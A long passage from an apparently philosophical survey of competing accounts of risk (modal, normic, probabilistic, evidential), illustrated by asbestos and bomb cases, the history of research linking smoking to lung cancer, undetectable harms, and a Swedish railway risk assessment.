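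Smith (2023) argues in *An objection to the modal account of risk* that if risk is modal, the advice "Drill as long as the risk is low" is useless. Suppose a friend instead tells Ruth to drill as long as there is no asbestos in any wall in the neighbourhood. She can't reasonably judge that all the walls are free of asbestos unless she can judge that her own is, and if she can judge that, she has no reason to care about the others. The advice about risk has the same problem. A low modal risk means that there is no asbestos in the wall in any close world, and the actual world is one of those. To judge reasonably that the risk is low, Ruth must already be in a position to judge that her wall has no asbestos.

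This seems decisive against the modal account as a guide to whether to drill. Pritchard is right that people can be reasonably mistaken about objective facts, but Smith's point concerns what Ruth can reasonably judge. She needs to be able to think "there's only a low risk of asbestos, though there may be some", and on the modal account the first half of that thought can be true only if the second half is false. The power station example does not help the modal account, since a backup system normally makes a disaster less probable as well.

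One could instead rank worlds by how similar they are to how the evidence suggests things are. O'Sullivan and Mace point out that this would make the two walls equally risky. But it would give up Pritchard's claim that risk is objective, meaning independent of evidence, and it would still count Bomb 1 and Bomb 3 as equally risky.

Smith concludes that risk is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. Suppose two people have bet on heads, and only one has seen the coin land heads. The one who hasn't looked says there is a high risk that it landed tails, and the other says there is none. It is better to say that both are right, each relative to their own evidence. If only one could be right, it would have to be the one who looked. Whoever knew the outcome would then always be the authority on the risk, and every risk would be either maximal or zero.

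Smith allows that if a coin has two heads and no one involved knows it, it was in one sense false that there was a high risk of tails. He suggests that we sometimes assess a risk relative to the evidence plus certain significant facts about the world. Those facts never include the one in question, such as whether the wall contains asbestos.

That restriction may be too weak. The coin's having two heads is a different fact from its having landed heads, but the first guarantees the second. Suppose Ruth's attic contains an accurate but unread invoice from her builder for asbestos sheeting. If we add what the invoice records to her evidence, her risk is close to certainty while Colin's is not, so the two walls differ after all. Smith needs a reason to count the coin's second head but not the invoice. The unexamined photographs of Apophis raised the same difficulty.

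### A theory that counts all the worlds

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, argue that the normic account has a version of the same fault. On the modal account, the actual world alone can make a claim maximally risky, and on the normic account, any one maximally normal world can. For example, it would be perfectly normal for a tossed coin to land heads or to land tails, so on the normic account both results are maximally risky, though they can't both happen.

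They also complain that neither account lets risks be added together. Suppose Jani must buy you a hamburger if you throw a six, and Leinonen must if you throw a five or a six. Leinonen is more likely to have to buy one. But the closest and most normal worlds in which you throw a five or a six are no closer or more normal than those in which you throw a six, so both accounts make the two bets equally risky.

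Ebert and colleagues had counted this as an advantage, because some established practices seem to assume that low risks stay low when we combine them. A theft conviction, for example, requires proof that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it, and lacked the owner's permission. Courts apply the standard of proof to each element separately. If each finding has a 4% probability of being wrong, and at most one can be wrong, the probability that the defendant is innocent is 12%. One may well conclude that the 12% is real and that courts should worry about it.

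Hirvelä and Paterson's own theory takes account of every world in which a claim is true, but gives closer worlds more weight. Each world gets a similarity score, which is 1 for the actual world and smaller for the others. The risk of a claim P is then

R(P) = total score of the worlds in which P is true / total score of all the worlds

Their illustration has five worlds, with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. Suppose Ruth's wall contains asbestos in the actual world, which scores 1, and in the world that scores 0.5. Her risk is 1.5/3, or 50%. Suppose Colin's wall contains it in one of the worlds that score 0.7 and in the world that scores 0.5. His risk is 1.2/3, or 40%.

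This is a clear improvement on the modal account. Ruth's risk is no longer maximal, risks add up, and Bomb 1 is riskier than Bomb 3. Bomb 1 is also riskier than Bomb 2, provided that neither explodes, though Hirvelä and Paterson accept that Bomb 2 is riskier if the three unlikely events do happen. But two neighbours with the same evidence still face different risks, and neither can tell whose is greater. Including many more worlds would make the actual one count for less, but Ruth's house will also contain asbestos in most of the close worlds, so the difference in risk may remain.

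### Accepting that every truth is maximally risky

Grossi (2025), by contrast, argues in *Are all truths maximally risky?* that they are. He starts from the idea that if someone shoots you, you were not safe from being shot, whatever your evidence was. Risk in the modal sense is the opposite of safety, so anything bad that happens was a risk. Ruth isn't safe from asbestos if it is in her wall, and she can't conclude that she is safe without taking a view on whether it is there. Grossi argues that if this is acceptable for safety, it can't be an objection to the modal account of risk.

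He then appeals to the way we use "would" in thinking about risk. A bad jumper who would fall in if he tried to leap across a stream, and who does try, is at high risk of falling in, even if he believes he is an excellent jumper. Grossi generalises this into a rule:

*If B would be true if A were, and A is true, then the risk of B is high.*

Any claim would be true if it were true, so by this rule every true claim is high risk. He adds that two claims have the same risk if each would be true if the other were. On a standard logic of such conditionals, any two true claims meet that test, so all truths, including logical truths, have the same risk. Since nothing can be riskier than a logical truth, every true claim then has maximal risk.

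To make the result less strange, Grossi describes John, who has lived for over a month in a house with nuclear waste buried in the garden. The radiation is strong enough to kill anyone who lives there for a month. John is surely at high risk of dying from it. But the waste could hardly kill him if it weren't there, so there must also be a high risk that it is there.

The case supports the modal account less than it seems to, because Grossi has told his readers about the waste. Given what they know, the waste is certainly there and John will very probably die of it. Both are presumably very improbable given what John knows. Anyone who keeps to one body of evidence avoids the oddity of calling one of these risks high and the other low. The case of the jumper is similar, since we have been told how badly he jumps.

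Grossi's remark about safety is harder to dismiss. Ruth isn't safe from asbestos, and Colin is. But we can explain this by saying that her wall contains a hazard and his does not, without adding that her risk was maximal. Grossi thinks that the modal notion and probability are both legitimate, and that Hirvelä and Paterson confuse them in their dice examples.

### Smith's reply to the unified theory

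In his 2026 reply to Hirvelä and Paterson, Smith argues that their theory is hardly a rival to the probabilistic account. He uses a case that he finds hard to explain in terms of probability. There is one bullet somewhere in a pile of a million six-chamber revolvers. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. The probability of a shot is 1 in 6 million. The man's behaviour is still appalling, and Smith thinks a natural explanation is that he subjects his victim to a high risk of death. The bullet has to be somewhere, and no special explanation would be needed if it were in the chamber now moving into line with the barrel.

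The unified theory can't give this result. If the bullet could equally easily have been in any chamber, each possibility gets an equal share of the total score, so the risk shrinks as the pile grows, just as the probability does. Smith argues that if such cases persuade people to give up the probabilistic account, they should reject the unified theory too; otherwise, they have no reason to leave the probabilistic account. Hirvelä and Paterson partly anticipate the comparison. They say their theory can be seen as a way of assigning prior probabilities, with closer worlds getting higher ones. It then resembles Carnap's scheme of weights, except that nobody can know the weights without knowing which world is actual.

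However, the revolver case may not show that the risk is high. We may be appalled because the man aims a gun at someone's head for no good reason. If the victim had to choose between the revolver and a car journey that was more likely to kill them, it would be sensible to choose the revolver.

Smith also repairs the normic account. He imagines worlds arranged in nested spheres, with the most normal ones in the smallest sphere, and measures normic risk on a scale with two sides:

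normic risk of P = number of spheres throughout which P is true − number of spheres throughout which P is false

If Ruth's evidence makes asbestos and its absence equally normal, the smallest sphere contains worlds of both kinds, and the risk is 0, the midpoint of the scale. If she has a clean certificate, none of the most normal worlds contain asbestos, and the risk is negative. If a laboratory has found fibres in a sample, the absence of asbestos would need explaining, and the risk is positive. Heads and tails each have a risk of 0, so they are no longer both maximally risky. Bomb 1 also has a risk of 0, but Smith says that even a middling risk counts as high when the outcome is so terrible.

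The repair solves only part of the problem. Jani's bet and Leinonen's are both at the midpoint, as are Bomb 1 and Bomb 3. Smith accepts that normic risks don't add up the way probabilities do and considers this integral to the theory.

Hirvelä and Paterson have another objection, about explanation itself. If you bend a stick of dry spaghetti until it breaks, it breaks into three or more pieces, not two. This calls for an explanation, and reputedly perplexed Richard Feynman. Someone who has broken hundreds of sticks knows what the next one will do but may still not know why. If needing an explanation makes an event abnormal, the risk of getting three or more pieces is low even for someone who knows it will happen. A defender could say that the next stick needs no *special* explanation, since it will behave like all the others. But that makes normality look more like frequency, and Ebert and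 colleagues wanted to keep the two separate.

### Different risks for different decisions

Because each account has counterexamples, O'Sullivan and Mace ask what people need the concept of risk for. They answer that it helps us make decisions that reduce harm and loss when we don't know what will happen. They then work out what risk would have to be like to serve that purpose, and conclude that it takes different forms in different situations.

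O'Sullivan and Mace's central case is a woman deciding whether to run a marathon. About one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest during or soon after a race, usually because of an undetected heart condition. The modal risk is no use to her, because it depends on whether she has such a condition. They think probability is not much better, because she would need figures for people like her and the skill to combine them, and the result would not tell her whether she will die. But she can easily see that sudden death in someone with no symptoms would need a special explanation. They conclude that the everyday core of the concept of risk is normic.

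For decisions about many people, such as a city councillor's decision whether to hold the marathon, O'Sullivan and Mace say that risk is probabilistic. Each runner's death would be abnormal, so the normic risk that *some* runner will die is also low. But with 10,000 runners the probability of a death is about 10%, and the councillor should arrange for defibrillators. In one study, 88% of the runners who survived a cardiac arrest had received help from a defibrillator at the scene, compared with 35% of those who died. O'Sullivan and Mace reserve modal risk for cases in which no one's evidence matters, such as an asteroid heading for Earth that nobody has any reason to suspect. We can still say that a collision is high risk, and they think only a notion of risk that is independent of evidence can explain this.

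They apply the scheme to the earlier examples. Ruth is one person making one decision, so her risk is normic and the same as Colin's. They say Pritchard is right about the bombs because his readers are onlookers who can't intervene, so they judge the modal risk.

The argument about Ruth is convincing up to a point. If risk is supposed to help her decide whether to drill, it can't depend on the one thing she doesn't know. The treatment of the bombs is much less convincing, because the respondents in the survey couldn't intervene either, and most of them judged the risks equal.

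The choice between probability and normality is also less clear than the marathon suggests. Suppose the runner knows that one of her parents has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition, so she has a 50% chance of having it too. O'Sullivan and Mace estimate that a runner with the condition has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in the race. They say she can usefully treat the run as fairly high risk because such a death would not be particularly abnormal. Perhaps she should, but a sensible person would want to know whether the chance was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2, and normality doesn't distinguish the two. A rough estimate would be enough.

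*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* gives a more general argument for relying on probability in decisions. If two threats are equally probable and equally bad, but one is more remote or less normal, the modal and normic accounts treat that one as the smaller risk. They could still do so if that threat were slightly worse, for example if Bomb 2 would kill a few more people than Bomb 1. Someone who always chose on that basis would cause more deaths over time.

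One could try to give each notion of risk its own task within a single decision. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith uses normic risk to pick out the possibilities that are too small to bother with, within a broader framework of expected utility. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to this combination, which Smith tries to answer in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The combination at least begins to address Hirvelä and Paterson's complaint about pluralism, that nobody has explained how to calculate with two kinds of risk at once.

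O'Sullivan and Mace therefore shift much of the dispute from what risk is to which kind of risk a given decision requires. Suppose a health department is deciding whether to warn everyone in Ruth's street, where 200 houses date from the 1970s and each owner has a surveyor's certificate. The department should presumably go by the probability that some of the certificates are wrong. Ruth is deciding only about her own wall, so on O'Sullivan and Mace's view she should go by whether an error would be abnormal. If the department advises her to have the wall tested and she sees no need, they still disagree about the same question, whether to test her wall, and someone has to say which kind of risk should decide it.

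But whichever kind decides it, the answer will be the same for Colin. The probability and normality accounts still differ over how to weigh the evidence, and on both, the asbestos itself matters only through the evidence it leaves. The modal account better fits what people say afterwards. If a laboratory finds asbestos in the dust on Ruth's floor, she may well say that she was at risk without knowing it, while Colin, whose dust is clean, says that there turned out to be no risk. On Smith's view, each is now speaking relative to the laboratory's results, which neither had when they started drilling.

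## Smoking before anyone knew it caused cancer

The New York physician Isaac Adler began his 1912 book on lung cancer by asking whether such a rare disease deserved a book. He could find only 374 cases in the world's medical literature. Cigarettes were still uncommon too. American adults smoked an average of about 54 a year in 1900, compared with more than 4,000 in the early 1960s. Doctors had long suspected that pipe smoking caused lip cancer, but almost nobody thought that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

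Suppose a clerk called Walter took up smoking in 1900, at 20, and was soon smoking 25 cigarettes a day. Most people would now say that he was already at risk of lung cancer. Unlike Ruth, who knew that asbestos was dangerous but not whether her wall contained any, Walter knew what he was smoking, but neither he nor his doctor knew that it was dangerous. Hardly anyone's credence that cigarettes would give him lung cancer was much above zero, and the evidence of the time gave them little reason to raise it. So if Walter was at risk in 1900, his risk did not consist in what people then believed or in what their evidence supported.

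### Running a risk and taking one

*The Cognitive Status of Risk* (Valverde, 1991) summarises a distinction that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew in his 1983 book *Risk*. People *take* a risk when they consciously choose a course of action, and *run* a risk when it exists for them, whether or not they know about it. Walter ran a risk of lung cancer but did not take one. A clerk who starts smoking today after reading the warning on the packet does both.

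Rescher therefore treated being at risk as an objective condition. Taking a risk requires a state of mind, but a person runs a risk whenever something bad might happen to them, just as someone can be in debt without knowing it.

Some people fall between the two. The German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer refused to believe that bacteria alone could cause cholera, and in 1892 he drank a tube of them to prove his point. *Objektiva risker?* (Persson 2003) quotes the poet Wisława Szymborska's account, in which Pettenkofer stayed perfectly healthy and boasted for the rest of his life that he had been right. He certainly ran a risk. He knew what his opponents thought would happen and drank the bacteria for that reason, but he did not think he was risking anything. Rescher's distinction leaves it unclear whether he also took a risk.

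Rescher (2021), in *Risk Theory*, holds that we can measure the possible outcomes, the overall expectation, the threat and even luck, but that risk itself is not a single measurable quantity, because it has several components and we have to judge it in context. This later view is compatible with the earlier one that risk is objective, since a person's health is also an objective condition even though no single number captures it.

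Persson discusses coal mining, where accidents per ton of coal fell considerably between 1950 and 1970 but accidents per worker hardly changed. A mining company would quote the first figure and a trade union the second. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer concludes from such choices of measure that there is no objective risk "out there" to perceive. Persson replies that both figures might describe objective risks, even though they show different trends. In the same way, Walter's risks per cigarette, per year and over his lifetime are different quantities, and we can say that he was at risk without choosing one of them.

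### Thompson's real risk

The American philosopher Paul Thompson argued that we need a notion of "real risk" to describe people like Walter. Valverde quotes the definitions that Thompson gave in 1986:

- *Real risk* is the combination of chance and negative consequence that exists in the world.
- *Observed risk* is an evaluation of that combination using a theoretical model of the physical world.
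- *Perceived risk* is an estimate of real risk that somebody makes without such a model.

Thompson called the gap between real and observed risk "erroneous analysis", and the gap between real and perceived risk "erroneous judgment". In 1900 Walter perceived almost no risk of lung cancer. Nobody had a model of how smoking affects the lungs, so there was no observed risk. If there was also no real risk, Walter made no mistake about his cigarettes, and later researchers had nothing to discover.

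*Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism* (Thompson 1990) criticizes the standard picture of risk management, in which experts first appraise risks more or less objectively and the public or its representatives then decide subjectively which ones are acceptable. One reason Thompson gives for distinguishing real from perceived risk is that we run risks we are unaware of, and perhaps could not have been aware of. The risks we could not have been aware of matter most here. We might call Walter's risk evidential, relative to what people ought to have known, if his doctor could easily have discovered the danger, but this is much harder to do if nobody could have known.

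Persson reports a similar argument from the Swedish researchers Åsa Boholm and Celio Ferreira. Builders used asbestos for many years before anyone established that it caused cancer. Boholm and Ferreira say that the builders were at risk all along, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why societies set up institutions to look for undiscovered risks.

### Valverde's objection

Valverde objects to the idea of real risk. On a line from perceived risk to real risk, observed risk lies somewhere in between, and better analysis is supposed to move it towards the real end. But analysts have no independent view of real risk, so they can't tell how close they are to it or whether they have reached it. Valverde concludes that anyone who believes in real risk must accept that there are exact values analysts ought to aim for, and that it is possible to know them with certainty. He considers both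 commitments misguided.

This confuses whether a fact exists with whether anyone can be certain of it. Mount Everest had a height in 1700, when nobody could measure it, and surveyors today can improve their estimates without ever being certain of the last centimetre. They learn which methods are better by comparing the results of different methods and checking whether repeated measurements agree. Risk analysts can test their methods too, as doctors do when they compare a heart-attack calculator's predictions with what happens to patients. So there may be a fact about Walter's risk even if nobody can be certain of it.

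Valverde also says that the idea of a right or wrong risk estimate presupposes determinism. If anything, it presupposes indeterminism, because the caesium atom's 2.3% chance of decaying looks most like a fact about the world if the decay is *not* determined.

His own position also allows for cases like Walter's. He recommends fallibilism, the view that new evidence might always overturn what we now accept, and says that this leaves open the possibility of risks nobody knows about. But he prefers a conception on which risk is "not independent of human knowledge", so he would have to explain what an unknown risk is. Perhaps it is one that we would recognise if we learnt more. If so, something about cigarettes must already explain why learning more would lead us to recognise a risk in them and not in, say, boiled sweets.

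Valverde's objection is stronger against an exact figure for Walter alone, which would raise the same reference-class problem as Joan's. But we can say that Walter was at risk without giving an exact figure. For that claim to be true, it may be enough that smoking as he did causes lung cancer in some people and that nothing protected him.

Thompson's own account of when risks are real has a related problem. His "causal answer" is that a risk is real when there is sufficient reason to suspect a causal sequence that would produce the unwanted event. Valverde's main objection is that causes often only make their effects more probable. His revision requires sufficient reason to believe in a causal sequence that could, with high probability, produce the event. This helps with smoking, but the word "high" would have to be dropped because most heavy smokers never get lung cancer.

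Neither version fits Walter. In 1900 a causal sequence led from cigarettes to cancer, but people had hardly any reason to suspect it. Taken literally, the causal answer implies that his risk wasn't real until researchers found such reasons, which contradicts Thompson's argument from risks that nobody could have been aware of. The obvious fix is to require only the causal sequence, not a reason to suspect it.

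However, Thompson did not see himself as a simple defender of real risk. He and Valverde each accused the other of keeping too much of the notion of real risk that dominated risk analysis. In *Reply to Valverde* (1992), Thompson complains that Valverde's probabilistic framework does not go far enough in rejecting it.

Thompson later turned from whether risk is real to what the word means. *Competing Conceptions of Risk* (Thompson and Dean, 1996) contrasts two extreme views. A pure probabilist thinks that probability is essential to risk. Other features, such as whether people chose the risk, can affect how we react to it but not whether it is a risk, just as an eye's colour can affect how we react to it but not whether it is an eye. A pure contextualist thinks that risk is more like the concept of a game. Games often have opponents, rules or time limits, but no single feature belongs to them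 all. On this view, calling something risky may sometimes just mean that it is unfamiliar or outside our control.

Contextualism explains rather well why smoking didn't *seem* risky. By the 1930s cigarettes were familiar, people chose to smoke them, and no dramatic accident had killed many smokers at once. But when we look back and say Walter was at risk, we mean that cigarettes might have killed him, not that they were unfamiliar or forced on him.

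Someone who thinks risk is always relative to evidence can also explain what we say about Walter. On Smith's view, we are speaking relative to our own evidence. He also allows us to add certain facts about the world to that evidence, which works better for Walter than it did for Ruth. Unlike the invoice in her attic, the fact that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't settle the outcome, so adding it still leaves a risk between 0 and 1. The most natural meaning of Walter's "real risk" is probably how probable the cancer was given what cigarettes do to people, leaving out the details of his cells that would settle whether he got it.

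### Harm that nobody can detect

Walter's risk eventually came to light. Valverde's objection would be stronger if no one could ever check for the risk, and Hansson describes cases close to that. He imagines three chemicals, each of which reaches 1,000 people and gives five of them a cancer they would not otherwise have had.

| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
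| **A** | A rare liver cancer | almost 0 | 5 |
| **B** | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| **C** | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

We can identify the victims of substance A, because practically nobody gets this liver cancer without it. With B, we may be able to tell that there are more cases of leukaemia than expected, but not which five of the 15 patients would otherwise have been well. With C, we can't tell that there are any extra cases among the ordinary ones, so Hansson calls its effect undetectable even in the group as a whole.

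He counts B as detectable by the usual statistical standards, but 1,000 people are not quite enough. If 10 cases are normal, 15 or more will occur by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. With 10,000 people, the numbers would be 100 and 150, and an excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The harm per person is the same in both studies, but researchers' ability to detect it depends on how many people they study.

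A bigger study would help less with C. When 100 cases are normal, luck alone gives 105 or more about one time in three. Among 100,000 people, C would add 500 cases to the normal 10,000, too many to explain by luck. But C raises the rate of lung cancer by only a twentieth, and the people exposed to it might easily smoke slightly more than everybody else, which could produce the same increase. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about a tenth of the normal rate.

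This means that many deaths from common diseases can go undetected. About one person in ten dies of coronary disease, so an exposure that raised that rate by a tenth could kill one in every hundred people exposed and still escape detection. Yet when regulators propose a level below which a fatal risk no longer matters, they usually choose one in 100,000 or one in a million. Hansson calls the difference between those levels and the risks that can be detected the "ethical gap".

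In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an American organisation of radiation safety specialists, recommended against giving numerical risk estimates for small radiation doses. It wanted people to stress instead that no harm could be detected, and it described zero health effects as the most likely outcome. Hansson thinks this is untenable. If someone pours a little hot water into a lake, we know from physics that the lake is warmer, even though no thermometer will register the difference.

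Five of the people exposed to C will get lung cancer because of it, whether or not anyone can count them. This seems a good answer to Valverde if he means that there is no fact about a value that nobody can check. He could reply that we know about C's victims only because Hansson has told us about them, just as we knew about the nuclear waste in John's garden. That is a fair warning about imaginary cases, but the lake shows that we can have good reasons to believe in an effect we can't observe. Toxicologists might have such reasons for C if high doses caused cancer in animals by a mechanism that also works in people.

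Hansson's numbers don't establish each person's exact risk. We would expect the same five extra cases whether C gave each of the 1,000 people a 0.5% chance of cancer, or was certain to give cancer to five people with an unusual gene and harmless to the other 995. In the second case, we could say that everybody had a 0.5% risk if we ignored the gene, or that most people had none if we took it into account.

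### The divers

In the 1970s oil companies sent many divers to work offshore. Aven (2010) imagines a risk analyst of the time estimating the probability that a diver will develop health problems from this work during the next 30 years. Nothing strongly suggests that he will, so the analyst settles on 1%. Many of the real divers later developed severe health problems.

Aven objects to treating the 1% as the whole of the risk, not to how the analyst read the evidence. The number does not show how little anyone understood about what deep diving does to the body over decades. A 1% probability based on the records of 50,000 retired divers would look the same. He therefore recommends that analysts report their probabilities together with the knowledge and assumptions behind them. In a real case, engineers reassessed a gas plant near Stavanger after working out its design in detail. The estimated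 frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times higher than in the first assessment.

The asteroid's 3% also changed quickly, but astronomers had a good theory of how asteroids move and knew they needed better measurements of one orbit. The diving analyst had no comparable theory, so he could not have said which observations might change his figure or by how much. A measure of resilience is of little use here because it requires a list of the facts we might learn.

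Relative to the evidence of the time, the risk to the divers may have been 1%, though evidence that thin may not have supported any particular number. But a diver whose health has since failed will probably say that the analyst underestimated the risk. In Thompson's terms, the observed risk was lower than the real one. Aven includes uncertainty in his definition of risk, so he cannot as easily speak of a real risk that the analyst underestimated. He can still say that the prediction was poor and that the description of the risk left out something important.

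### How researchers found the link

Unlike the effect of substance C, the effect of cigarettes on the lungs is enormous. It went unnoticed for so long because cancer usually takes decades to develop, and because few people had smoked cigarettes heavily before the First World War. As lung cancer became more common in the 1920s and 1930s, doctors also blamed car exhaust, tar on the roads, poison gas and the influenza of 1918.

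Fritz Lickint, a doctor in Saxony, was one of those who suspected that tobacco caused lung cancer. In 1929 he pointed out that most lung cancer patients were smokers. That alone proves little, since most German men smoked. Showing that smoking was more common among patients requires comparing them with people who did not have the disease, a method now called a *case-control study*.

Franz Hermann Müller, a physician in Cologne, made such a comparison in *Tobacco Abuse and Lung Cancer* (1939). He collected the smoking histories of 86 men with lung cancer, largely by sending questions to the relatives of those who had died, and compared them with 86 healthy men of similar age. Only three of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. Müller put 25 of the men with cancer and four of the healthy men in his heaviest category of smokers.

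Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger of the University of Jena followed with *Lung Cancer and Tobacco Consumption* (1943). They wrote to the families of people who had died of lung cancer and to 700 healthy men in Jena, and obtained usable answers about 93 men with the disease and from 270 without it. They also asked about people who had died of other cancers, in case relatives of any cancer patient tended to overestimate how much the patient had smoked. They found no comparable link between tobacco and the other cancers.

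Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reached the same result in Britain with a larger and more careful study, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients without the disease, matched by sex and approximate age. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it.

Doll and Hill worried that interviewers might press harder for evidence of smoking when they knew a patient had lung cancer. They could check this because some of the diagnoses turned out to be wrong. The interviewers had believed these patients had lung cancer, but the patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. So the interviewers' expectations could not explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

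A case-control study starts from people who are already ill, so it does not directly show what share of smokers fall ill. But because lung cancer is rare in any one year, we can estimate how many times as likely smokers are to get it by dividing the ratio of smokers to non-smokers among the patients by the same ratio in the comparison group. Müller's numbers give

(83 / 3) / (72 / 14) ≈ 5.4

| | Non-smokers among men with lung cancer | Non-smokers among other men | Smokers' risk as a multiple of non-smokers' |
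|---|---|---|---|
| **Müller, 1939** | 3 of 86 | 14 of 86 | 5.4 |
| **Schairer and Schöniger, 1943** | 3 of 93 | 43 of 270 | 5.7 |
| **Doll and Hill, 1950** | 2 of 649 | 27 of 649 | 14.0 |

These multiples are rough, since each is based on two or three non-smokers with cancer. If Doll and Hill had found four instead of two, their multiple would have been about 7. But all three studies show a large difference in the same direction.

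In 1951 Doll and Hill asked British doctors how much they smoked, received more than 40,000 usable replies, and then recorded who died, so their study did not depend on anyone's memory of the past. By 1956, lung cancer was killing 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking men each year and 1.66 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 grams of tobacco or more a day (about 25 cigarettes), a rate about 24 times as high. In three years, smoking at this level would cause nearly five extra deaths per 1,000 men, about the same number as each of Hansson's chemicals. But the rate among non-smokers is so low that heavy smoking resembles substance A. If a man who smoked as much as Walter got lung cancer, the odds were better than 20 to 1 that he would not have got it without smoking.

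### A true claim with Nazi support

The Jena study came out of an institute for research into the dangers of tobacco, which opened in 1941 with 100,000 Reichsmarks from Hitler's Chancellery. The historian Robert Proctor describes its background in *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999). The institute's director, Karl Astel, was an SS officer and the rector of the university. He also ran Thuringia's office for racial affairs, which promoted forced sterilisation. He and other Nazi officials opposed tobacco partly because they thought it damaged the German "race". Lickint's research helped their campaign, but he had already lost his hospital post in 1934 because of his politics. Historians know little about Müller's politics.

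The 1943 study provided early support for a true claim about risk, but readers at the time had good reason to be suspicious of its origins. The researchers worked under a murderous regime, at an institute whose founders had decided that tobacco was harmful before it did any research, and a study that cleared cigarettes might have been unwelcome. Independent studies later confirmed the result. Doll and Hill used different patients in a different country, and the British doctors described their smoking before any of them died of lung cancer.

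The Jena numbers were also better evidence than their origins might suggest. Schairer and Schöniger explained how they had collected their data, included a comparison with other cancers, and got nearly the same multiple as Müller had in Cologne. Readers could examine all of this without trusting Astel, but they still had to trust that nobody had invented or suppressed replies, which is why the later studies mattered so much.

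### Fisher's gene and the tobacco industry

R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, made the best scientific argument against blaming cigarettes. He smoked a pipe and was a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers. In the late 1950s he suggested that an inherited trait might make people both want to smoke and prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then get the disease more often even if cigarettes were harmless.

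On Fisher's idea, "Walter's risk" might mean two different things. If Fisher was right, Walter's smoking was good evidence that he might get lung cancer, so it raised the evidential probability. But the danger came from his genes, so giving up cigarettes would not have made him safer.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 how much Fisher's explanation required. Suppose that a share *a* of smokers and a smaller share *b* of non-smokers have the trait, that it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*, and that smoking itself does nothing. Then smokers' risk, as a multiple of non-smokers', is

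(1 + a(r − 1)) / (1 + b(r − 1))

This is always less than *a/b*, however large *r* is. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. Doll and Hill also found that the death rate from lung cancer fell among doctors who gave up smoking, which we should expect if cigarettes cause the disease but not if a gene explains the whole link.

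By then the American tobacco companies had organised a response. Their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to pay for research. The committee they set up spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on research into other aspects of cancer and other possible causes, such as heredity and viruses. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories, including the industry's own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the strategy.

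For a long time, the companies could say that nobody had *proved* the link, because proof can mean different things. Thompson and Dean describe the philosopher Carl Cranor's work on this problem. Scientists usually want to be at least 95% sure that they are not adding a false claim to scientific knowledge, whereas civil courts need only decide which side has the better evidence. Hansson argues that policymakers should sometimes act on evidence that would not yet justify a statement in a textbook. Müller's evidence from 86 patients perhaps did not prove that smoking causes cancer, but it would have justified a warning.

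The campaign is a problem for anyone who makes risk relative to the evidence of the person at risk. A smoker in 1960 who read mainly the companies' statements had weaker evidence of danger than one who read the *British Medical Journal*. If risk depends on that evidence, the first smoker ran a smaller risk, and the industry made its customers safer by misleading them. By the same reasoning, whoever removed the snake's rattles made Morantz's mailbox safer. A defender of evidential probability can avoid this result by using all the evidence that medical researchers had published. That works for 1960 but not for 1900, when almost no evidence of the danger existed. For Walter, the defender has to use evidence from after 1900 or add the fact that smoking causes cancer.

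Rescher's distinction between running a risk and taking one also mattered in court. Walter only ran a risk, so nobody could say he had accepted it. When smokers later sued, the tobacco companies often argued both that science had not shown that cigarettes cause cancer and that everybody had known about the danger for years, so the smokers had taken the risk knowingly. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the major American tobacco companies had for decades deceived the public about the effects of smoking.

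## A railway plan: risk as a relation between a threat and something valued

The dispute over cigarettes was about what caused lung cancer, which everyone agreed was bad. People planning a railway may agree about most of the causes and still name different risks, because they want to protect different things.

In 2004 the Swedish government decided to add a second track to a railway line north of Gothenburg. *The role of valuation practices for risk identification* (Boholm and Corvellec 2015) describes how planners dealt with the risks on one rural stretch of the line, near Trollhättan. Åsa Boholm, an anthropologist, sat in on all 23 planning meetings between March 2007 and the autumn of 2008. Some were internal meetings of the Rail Administration, the state agency then responsible for Sweden's tracks. Others included the county, the municipality and the regional transport company, and one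 was open to the public.

Swedish rules required the agency to assess the project's risks. In March 2007 eight of its officials and seven consultants, among them specialists in bridges, tunnels and polluted soil, spent a day beginning the assessment. An introduction defined risk as the product of a probability and a consequence, which is the expectation value again. Each person then wrote on sticky notes all the risks they could think of and what each one would harm: the schedule, the budget, the quality of the work, the environment, working conditions, trust between the partners, or third parties.

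Probability and consequence each got a score from 1 to 5, so the largest possible risk was 25. These are some of the scores that people proposed or agreed on that day, with their products:

| What might happen | What it threatened | Probability | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad planning or lack of competence** | The whole project | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| **Landslide into the Slumpån, a small river** | The river, and public trust | 3 | 5 | 15 |
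| **Too few contractors to choose from** | The budget | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| **Loss of trust in the Rail Administration** | The agency's reputation | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Discovery of ancient remains or a new species** | The schedule and the budget | 1 | 5 | 5 |

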